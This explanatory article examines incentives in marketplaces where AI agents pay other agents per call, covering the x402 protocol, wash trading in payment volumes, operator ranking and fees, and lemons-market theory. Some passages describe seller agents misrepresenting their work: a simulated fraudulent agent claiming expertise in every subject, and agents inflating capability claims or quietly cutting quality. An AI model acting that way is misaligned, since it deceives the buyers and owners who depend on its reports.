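# Incentives and responsibility in marketplaces where AI agents pay other agents per call

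## How does one AI agent buy a service from another?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf by searching, calling other software and acting on the results. Some agents can now pay for the software they call. A pay-per-call marketplace is a directory or platform where software buys and pays for tasks or answers one at a time. The buyer agent pays for a call, and the seller agent answers it. An agent owner is the person or firm that deploys either agent and gains from its work. A marketplace operator runs the listing, search, ranking or rating service that connects buyer and seller agents.

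These payments are usually well under a dollar, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which presents research by Visa and the data firm Artemis. Sending such small sums is now fairly easy, but judging the work they pay for is harder because the payment system checks only the payment, leaving the buyer to check the work. This is harder still when the seller also buys from other agents.

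### The forty-cent report

In an invented example, a user is about to pay a new supplier $20,000 in advance and asks an agent to check the company first. The user's agent finds a report agent, which sells due-diligence reports (background checks before a deal), and pays it $0.40 for one. To produce the report, the report agent pays $0.05 to a company-records agent for the supplier's registry entries and $0.10 to a summarising agent, which in turn pays $0.02 for a call to a language model. The report is favourable but wrong, and the user loses the $20,000.

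| Buyer | Seller | Price | Seller spends on further calls | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's agent | Report agent | $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.25 |
| Report agent | Records agent | $0.05 | none | $0.05 |
| Report agent | Summarising agent | $0.10 | $0.02 | $0.08 |
| Summarising agent | Model provider | $0.02 | none | $0.02 |

The $0.40 purchase is a composed call, meaning a paid call whose seller buys calls from other agents to complete it. The report agent is the orchestrator, which takes the task, buys parts of it and assembles the result. The loss is 50,000 times the price of the report, so a full refund would return 0.002% of it. The loss is also 400,000 times what the records agent earned, which matters if the fault lay in the registry entries.

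### One purchase, step by step

The user's agent could pay in several ways. The most widely adopted is x402, a protocol that puts a price and a signed payment inside an ordinary web request. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted about 199 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth $52.7 million, though much of that was not trade between agents. The protocol is named after 402, "Payment Required", one of the status codes a web server uses to answer a request. Engineers reserved the code in 1997, but it went unused because fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic. The crypto company Coinbase built x402 on it in 2025 and later handed the protocol to the x402 Foundation, which launched under the Linux Foundation in April 2026.

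With the sequence in Coinbase's *How it works* applied to the example, the purchase runs like this:

1. The user's agent sends a request to the report agent's web address, naming the supplier. It attaches no payment.
2. The report agent's server answers with code 402 and its terms: the price, the address to pay and the forms of payment it accepts.
3. The user's agent chooses an option, signs a payment of $0.40 and sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
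4. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, the service that checks an x402 payment and settles it on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The facilitator replies that the payment is valid.
5. The report agent does the work. At this point it buys from the records agent and the summarising agent, and each of those purchases can follow the same sequence.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer, waits for the blockchain to confirm it and returns the result.
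7. The server sends the report to the user's agent, with a confirmation of the payment.

In the third step, under the standard fixed-price scheme in the x402 specification, the buyer signs six items: its own address, the recipient's address, the amount, a start time, an end time and a random number that prevents the authorization from being used twice. The seller cannot raise the amount without invalidating the signature. But none of the six items describes the report, so the buyer has authorized a payment without signing anything like a contract for work.

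The facilitator's checks are just as narrow. It confirms that the signature is genuine, that the payer has the funds, that the amount and recipient match the seller's terms, and that the authorization is within its time limits. It also simulates the transfer. According to x402's *Facilitator* page, the facilitator never holds the money, and a seller can make the same checks without one. In practice, a few companies do most of this work. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined share of the three largest at 71% in May 2026, with Coinbase's alone at about a third.

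The order of the last steps matters most for incentives. The seller does the work before any money moves, so it risks settlement failing. The buyer then pays before seeing the result. Settlement takes about a second, and Coinbase warns that fixed-price payments are irreversible after that, with no chargebacks (the reversals a cardholder can request from a bank). The buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send the money back. In the specification's sample payment, the authorization lapses after 65 seconds. A seller on those terms would have to finish the report within that time, including the parts it buys from others, or go unpaid.

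Instead of fixing the price in advance, a seller can ask the buyer to authorize a maximum and then charge for what the job used. This suits work whose cost depends on the length of a model's output, but it leaves the seller to report the usage. For very frequent calls, a seller can collect many payments and settle them as a batch. Coinbase's facilitator charges $0.001 for each payment after the first 1,000 in a month, which is 0.25% of the price of the report and 5% of the price of the model call.

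The owner sets limits in advance, and no person approves a purchase when it happens. Coinbase's software lets an owner cap a single payment, cap total spending over a period and restrict which sellers the agent may pay. These limits work well against overspending, but in the example, a cap of $1 per payment would have allowed the $0.40 payment, and the $20,000 was never part of the agent's budget.

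### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer agent | Price, payment address and the seller's own description; afterwards, the result | How the seller made the result, what it spent, whom it hired |
| Seller agent | The request and the address of the paying wallet | Who owns the wallet, and what depends on the answer, unless the buyer discloses it |
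| Facilitator | The signed payment and the seller's terms, often with the web address of the service | The result |
| Marketplace operator | The listing, and payment records where it collects them | The content of calls that do not pass through it |
| Anyone reading the blockchain | Two addresses, an amount and a time | What the buyer bought, and who owns either address |

The user's agent therefore has no direct way to know that the records agent or the summarising agent exists. The records agent sees a five-cent query from an unfamiliar wallet and has no reason to think that $20,000 depends on it. Outsiders learn even less. Hodge points out that a scheduled script and an AI agent leave the same record on the blockchain, and that claims to own an agent's address are voluntary and unverified.

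An optional x402 extension has the seller sign both its offer and a receipt, which gives the buyer proof of what the seller offered, but Coinbase's software leaves the extension off by default. Forkast, a trade news site, describes wallets from the internet company Cloudflare that carry readable names linked to a customer's account, so that a seller can tell who is calling. *Agentic Hypercall Protocol (AHP)* (Campbell, 2026), a one-author proposal to the internet's main standards body, would instead add privacy by using a relay that settles payments and forwards encrypted requests and answers it cannot read. The relay would still issue signed proof of each payment, and buyers could rate only sellers they had paid.

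Hidden quality causes two problems, which economists call adverse selection and moral hazard. In adverse selection, good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones and pay both the same. A careful report agent faces this problem when it must match a careless rival's price of forty cents. In moral hazard, a seller gives less care or quality than it promised because the buyer cannot see the difference, as when a report agent wins the sale and then skips a check.

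### Data, judgement and custody

How far a seller can exploit what the buyer cannot see depends on the kind of service.

The answer to a fixed-price data query, such as the five-cent records lookup, is either right or wrong. The records agent could save money by serving an old copy of the registry, but a suspicious buyer can pay a second records agent five cents for the same lookup and compare the answers. This doubles the buyer's cost, which is often tolerable at these prices.

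The comparison doesn't hold for summaries and due-diligence reports, because they need judgement. Two honest reports on the same company can differ, and a poor one can read as fluently as a good one. Effort also costs the seller money. If the summarising agent switches to a model at half the price, it keeps nine cents instead of eight. The report agent receives a page that may look much the same, and the payment record would not show the change.

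When a seller handles the buyer's money, as an agent that places trades may do, the amount it can gain by cheating grows with the sum it holds. A seller of data or summaries can gain little more than the cost of the work it skips. Suppose the user had paid $0.40 to an agent that would hold the $20,000 and forward it to the supplier. By diverting 1% of the money, that agent would gain $200, or 500 times its fee.

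### Calling, describing and identifying an agent

x402 deals with payment alone. Before it can pay, a buyer agent has to find a seller, learn what it offers and send it a request in a form it accepts, and other standards cover those steps.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to see what tools a server offers and to call one. Agents can also make x402 payments through MCP. The server returns the price as a tool result with an error flag, and the agent repeats the call with its payment attached. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, connects agents to other agents. A seller publishes a machine-readable card that describes its skills and where to reach it, and the two agents can then exchange messages and results over a longer task. The seller writes the card itself, so the card is not an independent assessment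 of the service.

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for public registries meant to help buyers judge a seller. Each agent gets a lasting identity entry, past clients can attach feedback to it, and third parties can record the results of their own tests. The feedback may not be trustworthy, since a seller can control several wallets and use them to rate itself. In the example, the user's agent might read the report agent's card, look up its ERC-8004 entry, call it through MCP and pay through x402. The report could still be wrong even if all four steps work as designed.

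### Marketplaces and payment rails in 2026

The main marketplaces differ in how a seller gets in. x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* page describes Coinbase's Bazaar as a search index for services that charge per call. A service enters the index once it has completed one paid call through Coinbase's facilitator, with no application form. Coinbase advises buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement". Agentic.Market, which Coinbase opened in April 2026, is a public storefront for the same index. It displays prices, total calls, the number of distinct payers and the time of last activity (Prince and Organ, 2026, *Introducing Agentic.Market*). Coinbase has picked about 70 services to appear above the rest.

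Circle, which issues USDC, the dollar-pegged token used for nearly all x402 payments, is more selective. According to Circle's *Agent marketplace* page, sellers submit their services for review before listing, and the catalogue holds more than 600. Circle also screens sellers' wallets against sanctions lists and removes services that stop responding, but a check for responsiveness can't catch a records agent that answers promptly with old data. The crypto exchange Binance also runs a directory, which its *B402 Bazaar* page describes as pure discovery, meaning that calls go straight from buyer to seller. A rival exchange, OKX, opened OKX.AI on June 30, 2026. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) describes it as a place where agents hire one another and settle payment themselves.

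Payment rails, the systems that move the money, are also multiplying. The Machine Payments Protocol is the closest to x402. The payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched it in March 2026 for purchases by software, and Visa (2026) extended it to cards at the launch. Two other standards deal mainly with shopping on a person's behalf. Google's Agent Payments Protocol verifies that a user authorized an agent's purchases, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe lets people buy from merchants inside a chat.

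Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines dates from June 2026 and handles cards, bank accounts and stablecoins (tokens, like USDC, that track a currency). Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that it runs on x402 and describes a demonstration in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign. According to Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* page, the business approves a plan and a spending limit, the agent pays each supplier with a digital voucher, and suppliers add up their vouchers and submit them together for payment. Pooling the vouchers helps with fixed fees, since even ten cents on every call would be five times the price of the model call in the example.

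Mastercard (2026) also promises credentials for every agent and guaranteed settlement. With the credentials, a seller would know more about an agent than it could learn from a wallet address. The guarantee would ensure that the seller is paid, but not that the buyer gets good work. Cardholders are used to disputing bad purchases, but dispute procedures assume a single order that both sides can identify, and Visa concedes that there is no established way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

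## What do marketplaces reward, and how much of their trade is genuine?

In a count for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge found that known facilitators settled a total of $52.7 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026 on the blockchains Solana, Polygon and Base (which began at Coinbase). The average payment was about 26 cents.

Hodge then removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sales by anyone with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million. The last two filters rely on unusual patterns that don't prove a sale is fake, so they also remove some honest sellers that are new or have one big client.

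Hodge used a loose test and a strict one to estimate how much of the rest came from AI agents. Under the loose test, a payer counted as an agent if a facilitator had submitted its payments and those payments varied in amount and averaged less than a dollar. The strict test also required activity over several months and either an ERC-8004 registration or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the screened money (roughly $1.9 million over the whole period) under the loose test and 0.6% (roughly $154,000) under the strict one.

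Hodge concedes that the price condition may miss many agents. The summarising agent in the forty-cent example buys only two-cent model calls, so both tests would class it as a script. The condition can also lead to a script being classed as an agent. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. The prices it pays vary as an agent's might, but outsiders don't know what it is buying.

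### Why the totals differ

Published payment totals for the same 30 days can differ by a factor of 15. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data company Allium, and $1.6 million from Artemis after it filtered out wash trading (buying from oneself or an ally to make trade look larger).

Much of the disagreement over the volume of x402 trade is about what to count. On a blockchain, an x402 payment looks like any other transfer that one party signs and another submits. Bitquery counted all such transfers on five chains and got $2.59 billion for August 2026, but 88% of that went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted only transfers submitted by 30 known facilitators, which cut the total on Base over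 280 days from $772 million to $44.1 million. The data company Dune labels every x402 settlement as commerce between businesses, with high confidence, so its label can't separate real sales from circular ones.

The analytics firm Chainalysis reported in October 2026 that x402 payments on Base had passed 138 million. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes no step in that report for removing wash trading. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), Chainalysis found that calls to AI models were the largest category of purchase, followed by data and search.

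| Source | What the total covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Known facilitators on three chains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Known facilitators on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| FintecDaily | x402 on all chains, to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Visa | Artemis data without identified wash and test payments, to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
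| Bitquery | All signed transfers on five chains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Chainalysis also found that new wallets now make their first payment a median of 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025, and that about 90% of active wallets receive more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work, which may be right, but circular trade produces the same pattern. In one group of wallets that Ling and colleagues traced, the seller's address funded a buyer and received the money back 16 seconds later. Growth in payments was also very uneven, with November and December 2025 accounting for 78% of the payments in their count.

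Other payment networks are smaller. Visa estimates that the Machine Payments Protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. ASPERN's tracking site, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, counts about 414,000 jobs between agents on Base. It also finds that 446 addresses make 87% of the agent payments it tracks.

### How much is wash trading?

Wash trading is harder to detect in these marketplaces than on a stock or token exchange. The usual warning signs are automation, identical amounts and activity at all hours, but honest agents show all of these too. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever left the payer's own group. They traced who had funded each buying wallet, grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder, and tracked whether the money paid to the seller returned to the buyer's group.

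| What the trace shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Money provably goes nowhere: a wallet pays itself, or a closed group passes it round | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Buyer and seller belong to one linked group, which is not fully closed | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Seller is outside any group they could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Almost all of the self-payment came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. Some of the linked groups may be wash trading, while others may be companies internally moving money they hold for their customers' agents. Ling and colleagues put genuine independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's Bazaar, and the higher one includes everything they could not prove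 was circular.

That range is very wide, but other measurements fit within it. Hodge's screens used a different method and removed about the same share of value. The lower bound is about $20,000 a month, and x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 from 5,620 buyers to listed sellers on Base over 30 days. Both figures leave out sales by unlisted sellers.

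Payment records can't always show whether trade is genuine. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, found that 30 new wallets appeared on Polygon on January 18, 2026 and made 92% of that chain's x402 payments over the next two weeks. Nearly every payment was for one cent and went to an address belonging to AIsa, a platform that sells data to agents. Four Pillars thinks the traffic could be agents really buying data or bots inflating the figures. Bitquery found the same address still collecting one-cent payments in August, 5.7 million of them, worth $57,115. On Base, Ling and colleagues traced 31.6 million payments to an operator called lnpay, whose product page is titled "AIsa Payment Gateway", and found that 98% of the money returned to the wallet that had supplied it.

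Artemis has published the longest series of estimates, which vary widely. Its analyst Lucas Shin put the artificial share at 48% of payments and 81% of value as of December 2025, according to CryptoRank. Four Pillars (2026) gives an average of 64% of payments from November 2025 to early February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day and a fall to the 20% range by about January. Forkast gives about half. These estimates could all be right if the share fell steeply around the new year, since some are averages and others are snapshots. Nobody outside Artemis can check the figures, because the firm keeps its rules secret to stop wash traders from working around them.

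The Artemis filter also seems less strict than Ling and colleagues' method. It leaves 109.6 million payments across all chains, whereas they found only 20.5 million on Base that they could place outside a linked group. The two totals are much closer in value, at $15.0 million and $12.8 million. According to a later Artemis figure reported in The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, about 4,000 wallets account for 90% of the spending.

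### Why an operator wants volume

Economists call a marketplace a two-sided market because it has two groups of users, and each group values it for the presence of the other. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole showed in 2003 that the operator has to choose how to divide its charges between the two sides, as well as how much to charge in total. In their standard case, payment cards, shops pay for each sale, while cardholders often pay nothing or earn rewards.

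Mark Armstrong's 2006 model gives the price that a profit-seeking monopoly operator would set for each side. For sellers, it is

*p = f − αn + m*

where *f* is the cost of serving one seller, *α* is what one more seller is worth to each buyer, *n* is the number of buyers, and *m* is a markup that shrinks as sellers become more willing to leave. Suppose that a listing costs the operator $0.20 a month, 1,000 buyer agents each gain $0.001 from it, and the markup is $0.50. The best price is then $0.20 − $1.00 + $0.50, or minus $0.30. The operator does better by paying sellers to join and recovering the money from buyers.

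Free entry and an interest in growth are therefore sensible for a young marketplace. Chainalysis's head of research told Grigera Naón that x402 activity would attract more activity through the same network effects. But in Armstrong's formula the subsidy depends on *α*, the benefit to buyers, which is about zero for a dead or duplicate listing. An operator that counts listings or advertises its total calls will reward things that buyers don't value.

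### Admission, ranking and fees

Listing a service on Coinbase's Bazaar is nearly free, because it takes only one qualifying call, which the seller can make itself. When Ling and colleagues examined the catalogue in June 2026, it had 25,163 listings for the Base blockchain. These listings used only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. Just over half of the 910 web hosts still returned a valid payment request.

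Ranking services by sales would push dead listings down. The explorer site x402scan ranks them by completed payments, but Ling and colleagues regard this as a constant incentive to inflate the count. Coinbase counts distinct payers, which helps a buyer agent spot a service with thousands of calls but only one customer. x402station (2026) used those figures to flag 19 suspicious services in July, which made up 13.4% of the calls in the catalogue. A wash trader can respond by spreading purchases over more wallets. For example, lnpay's payments came from 337 wallets.

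Fees are low at every point. Bitquery found only one payment processor on Base that took a cut from payments themselves. It charged 1% on most of its business and earned $59,295 in August. Coinbase bills its $0.001 per payment separately, so Bitquery's figures would not include that charge. Facilitators also pay the blockchain's network fee on the buyer's behalf, which Bitquery puts at about a fifth of a typical payment on Base. As in Armstrong's model, they are paying for growth, but much of the money covers payments with no real buyer. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators spent about $356,000 on network fees for the payments in their study, including $241,000 for a few large operators whose payments mostly stayed within linked groups.

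### What a self-purchase costs

When a seller buys from itself, the price is not a real cost, because the money comes back. If a share *r* of the money returns, the cost of *N* purchases at price *p* with a fee *f* on each is

*N × [(1 − r) × p + f]*

When a wallet pays itself, *r* is 1 and the only cost is the fee. The seller also needs little capital, because it can keep reusing the same forty cents. Ling and colleagues estimate that lnpay's 31.6 million payments cost $6,917 in money that did not come back, or about a fiftieth of a cent each.

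How much a fee discourages this depends on how it is charged. The table compares Coinbase's flat fee, which starts after 1,000 free payments each month, with a 1% fee.

| Self-purchases in a month | Apparent sales | Cost at $0.001 each | Cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at $0.40 | $4,000 | $9 | $40 |
| 10,000 at $0.01 | $100 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 at $400 | $4,000 | $0 | $40 |

A flat fee raises the cost of inflating the number of payments, and a percentage fee raises the cost of inflating their value. Neither fee is much of an obstacle in the example. The report agent keeps $0.25 from each real sale, so it recovers the $9 spent on 10,000 fake sales if the higher ranking brings in 36 more customers. The fake sales don't require it to write any reports or buy the records and summaries that go into them.

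Even a small fee may discourage some payments when the aim is to make a very large number of them. Coinbase began charging its fee on January 1, 2026, and payments on Base fell by about 684,000 that day, the largest lasting fall that Ling and colleagues recorded. Some of the biggest groups of wallets were shutting down in the same month, and the study does not separate the two causes.

Rewards can easily outweigh fees. The sharp rise in x402 payments in October 2025 came with PING, a token that people obtained by making x402 payments. Ling and colleagues add that several tokens in the x402 ecosystem attract buyers with a story of growing payment numbers, which gives their holders a reason to want more payments from any source. In earlier markets for NFTs (one-of-a-kind digital tokens), Forkast connects the heaviest wash trading to the token rewards at LooksRare and X2Y2, where Dune flagged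 98% and 85% of the volume. On a third market, Blur, the figure was only about 11%, although its users were also expecting free tokens. Blur's rewards went largely to people who listed items and made bids, so a completed sale to oneself earned less.

### Paid placement, own services and lock-in

An operator can also sell the top places in its search results. Those places are worth more if buyer agents tend to take the first acceptable offer, as some experiments have found. In *Sponsored Discovery Mechanism for the Web of Open Agents*, Lacerda Benevides and dos Reis (2026) simulated a market in which agents built on older OpenAI models competed to answer exam questions. One fraudulent seller guessed at random, claimed to be an expert in every subject, and opened with twice the usual bid.

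When the highest bidder won each question, 36.6% of the answers were right, compared with 43.9% in a market of honest sellers. Counting sellers' own claims of expertise as well as their bids lowered accuracy to 35.0%, because the fraudulent seller inflated its claims as much as its bids. Adding a record of each seller's past answers raised accuracy to 41.2%, and also reducing a seller's whole score on questions outside its declared subject raised it to 43.4%. These records worked because every question had a known answer. A due-diligence report has no answer key, so a marketplace that sold placement for such reports would have less evidence to weigh against a high bid.

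An older argument for paid placement comes from the economist Phillip Nelson, who suggested in 1974 that good sellers can afford to advertise more because their customers return. In the example, a report agent that doesn't buy the records and summary keeps the whole $0.40, while an honest one keeps $0.25, so the cheat can outbid the honest agent for a customer who buys once. If customers return only to the honest agent, a second purchase brings its earnings to $0.50, and it can outbid the cheat. This works only if customers can tell which reports were bad.

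An operator that sells its own services has a further reason to bias the ranking. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above its rivals in search results. In agent marketplaces, admission rules could have a similar effect. The Bazaar excludes sellers that use only competitors of Coinbase's facilitator, however good their work is. This rule gives Coinbase payment records for each listed service, which are useful for ranking, and also brings it business.

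Sellers face little lock-in so far, because x402 is an open protocol and they can list in several directories at once. Buyer lock-in is the greater danger. Armstrong's model includes a case he calls a competitive bottleneck, in which each buyer uses one platform while sellers join them all. Each platform is then the only route to its own buyers and can charge sellers heavily for access. This could happen if agent software came with a single default directory, since an agent won't search others unless its owner sets it up to. Sellers would also be locked in if they could not take their ratings and credentials to another directory.

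### When an operator has reason to remove bad sellers

An operator that depends on repeat trade loses money when a bad seller drives buyers away, so it has a reason to remove the seller even if no law requires it. Suppose the operator earns a fee *φ* on each payment and a bad seller makes *n* sales a month. A fraction *d* of the buyers notice the bad work and leave the marketplace, and each would otherwise have made *k* more purchases. Each month the operator keeps the seller, it earns *φn* in fees and loses *φndk* in future fees. Removing the seller pays if *dk* is greater than 1, even if none of the seller's customers buys from someone else on the marketplace instead.

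Cheap, frequent calls easily meet that condition. If one buyer in ten notices and each of those buyers would have made 50 more purchases, *dk* is 5. But with 1,000 sales a month and a fee of $0.001, removing the seller gains the operator only $4 a month, too little to pay a person to look into a complaint. A 1% fee on forty-cent reports would raise the gain to $16. Operators therefore have most reason to remove sellers that software can catch, such as the unresponsive services that Circle takes down. A careless report agent is harder to catch. In the example, the user discovers the problem only after losing $20,000, and may well blame the supplier.

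Repeat trade does exist. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of the sellers on Base that took a payment in July 2026 took another in August, but among the roughly 1,300 with ten or more payments in July, about three quarters did. An operator that earns its fees from that group loses much more when a dissatisfied buyer leaves than one that depends on a token's price or on headlines about transaction growth. Removing a seller also has to keep it out. A seller that the Bazaar drops could return under a new wallet and web address for the price of one paid call, whereas on Circle's marketplace it would have to pass another review.

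## Why can poor sellers drive out good ones?

A marketplace that keeps its bad sellers can lose its good ones through adverse selection. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Only the owner of a used car knows whether it is good, so the price reflects the average car. Many owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer less. Akerlof counted the lost sales of good cars as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

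### The argument in cents

Suppose that a good call costs its seller 4 cents to supply and is worth 10 cents to the buyer, while a bad call costs 1 cent and is worth 2. If a share *q* of sellers is good and buyers can't tell which, the average call is worth

*10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q*

cents, and buyers will pay no more than that. Good sellers need at least 4 cents, so they leave when *q* is below one quarter.

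| Share of good sellers | Most that buyers will pay | Good seller's profit | Bad seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 cents | −1.2 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 25% | 4.0 cents | 0 | 3.0 cents |
| 50% | 6.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 90% | 9.2 cents | 5.2 cents | 8.2 cents |

In the top row, the good sellers leave, and buyers then pay the remaining sellers at most 2 cents per call. Each good call lost would have produced a combined gain of 6 cents for the buyer and seller. When more than a quarter of sellers are good, both kinds can keep trading. But the formula gives only the highest possible price. If a price war pushed the actual price below 4 cents, good sellers would leave no matter how many of them there were.

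With many grades of quality, the decline can go much further. In a version of Akerlof's example, sellers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents per call, and each call is worth one and a half times its cost to the buyer. If everyone sold, the average cost would be 5 cents and buyers would pay up to 7.5 cents. Sellers with costs above 7.5 cents would leave, the average cost would drop to 3.75 cents, and buyers would then pay no more than about 5.6 cents. This continues until nobody trades, even though every call was worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller.

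A minimum standard can stop the decline. Zhang, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance*, calculate that without one, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality (measured here by cost) to prevent collapse. With a minimum, willingness to pay anything more than the average is enough to keep average quality above that minimum. If no seller in the example spent less than 1 cent on a call, the decline would stop at an average of 2 cents, with the remaining sellers spending between 1 and 3 cents. Circle sets a low minimum of this kind by removing services that stop responding.

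Evidence from older markets is mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, cites a study of used pickup trucks that found no support for the theory and studies of car insurance with conflicting results. It adds that such tests are difficult, partly because real markets have developed ways to limit the problem. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among these.

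### When sellers choose their quality

So far, we have assumed that each seller is permanently good or bad and that the price only determines who stays in the market. In practice, an agent's owner can lower the agent's quality at any time.

At any common price, a bad seller earns 3 cents more per call than a good one because its costs are that much lower. One seller's choice barely affects average quality. In a market of 1,000 sellers, a single seller turning from good to bad lowers the maximum price buyers will pay by 0.008 cents. As Akerlof put it, the returns to good quality go mainly to the group whose average improves. Every seller therefore gains by cutting quality, whatever the others do. If they all do so, the price falls to 2 cents or less and nobody earns more than 1 cent per call. If all had stayed good, each could have earned up to 6 cents.

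This argument is separate from the one about sellers leaving, and the remedies differ. Whether good sellers leave depends on the price and on how many of them there are, so a higher price or a subsidy from the operator can keep them in the market. Neither would give a seller a reason to invest in quality, because the bad seller's advantage is 3 cents whether the price is 5 cents or 50. A seller has that reason only if its own quality affects what it is paid or how much business it gets later.

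### Advertised skills

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this theory to the skills that agents advertise. Neither an A2A card nor an MCP tool description has a standard field for how often the results are correct, so a careful summarising agent and a careless one can publish the same card.

Mittal's theoretical paper proves that free, unchecked claims can't separate reliable sellers from unreliable ones, because if any claim won more trust, every seller would make it. It then treats the two arguments separately. When sellers can pay to become reliable, none do. When their reliability is fixed, the good ones leave only if they could earn more elsewhere; otherwise both kinds stay. Mittal's main text describes the bad outcome as the only stable one, which is true only of the first case.

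The paper also includes a simulation in which half the sellers start out reliable. When claims go unchecked, almost no sellers are reliable after a few rounds. The simulation used no language models, and Mittal set reliability at 92% for the reliable sellers and 55% for the others, so it illustrates the proofs but doesn't test them on a real market.

The formal model assumes that every seller knows how good it is, as Akerlof's car owners do, which fits AI agents poorly. Mittal argues elsewhere in the paper that agents built on language models often overstate their abilities in good faith. The threat of a penalty won't deter an owner who believes the agent is reliable, although a test could still show that it isn't. Even a good newcomer has little evidence of its quality to show buyers, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) predicts that adverse selection will affect newcomers especially.

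### What buyers do with better information

An obvious remedy is to publish how accurate each seller is. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, with 330 people in a simulated market. In each of 30 rounds, a participant judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review, either alone or by handing the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, only 15%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. A correct decision earned 30 coins.

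Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The systems changed every round, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. A final group of 30 people, all in the market with nine lemons, saw a second score that identified every lemon.

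| Lemons among the ten systems | Lemons among those with high scores | Extra coins per ten rounds from seeing accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The scores helped people choose better AI systems but didn't lead them to use the systems more often. This benefit offset a doubling of the lemons from three to six. With nine lemons the scores helped little, because even someone who picked only high-scoring systems would get a lemon three times in four.

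Full information raised earnings in that market by 91.4 coins per ten rounds, or about three more correct decisions. Yet participants with full information handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right nine times in ten. This cost them an average of 147 coins each over the 30 rounds. Participants without full information handed over too many decisions, including about a third when nine systems in ten were lemons. They learned little about how common lemons were, even though they found out after every round whether the decision was right, while someone who buys a due-diligence report may wait months to find out.

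The study tests only the part of the theory about how buyers respond. Prices were fixed, and no seller could leave or cut its quality. The buyers were also people, and software may use scores more consistently. Perhaps most importantly, the researchers supplied the scores, whereas in an agent marketplace the seller writes its own description.

### Signalling and screening

A seller's claim about itself is informative if a bad seller would find it too expensive to make. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, demonstrated this with education. In Spence's example, able workers produce 2 and others produce 1. Each unit of education costs an able worker ½ and anyone else 1, and it adds nothing to what they produce. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. Able workers will study if

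*2 − y/2 > 1*

and the others won't if

*2 − y < 1*

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups. If education cost everyone the same, it would not distinguish them. Signalling is also wasteful. The less able workers are worse off than they would be without it, and the more able workers can be too.

AI has weakened some signals by making them easy to produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined cover letters on Freelancer, a site for hiring freelance workers, after AI writing tools became available there. The letters became less useful to employers for judging applicants, although the study found no effect on overall hiring rates or wages. An agent's card is also a weak signal because a model can write a convincing one with almost no effort.

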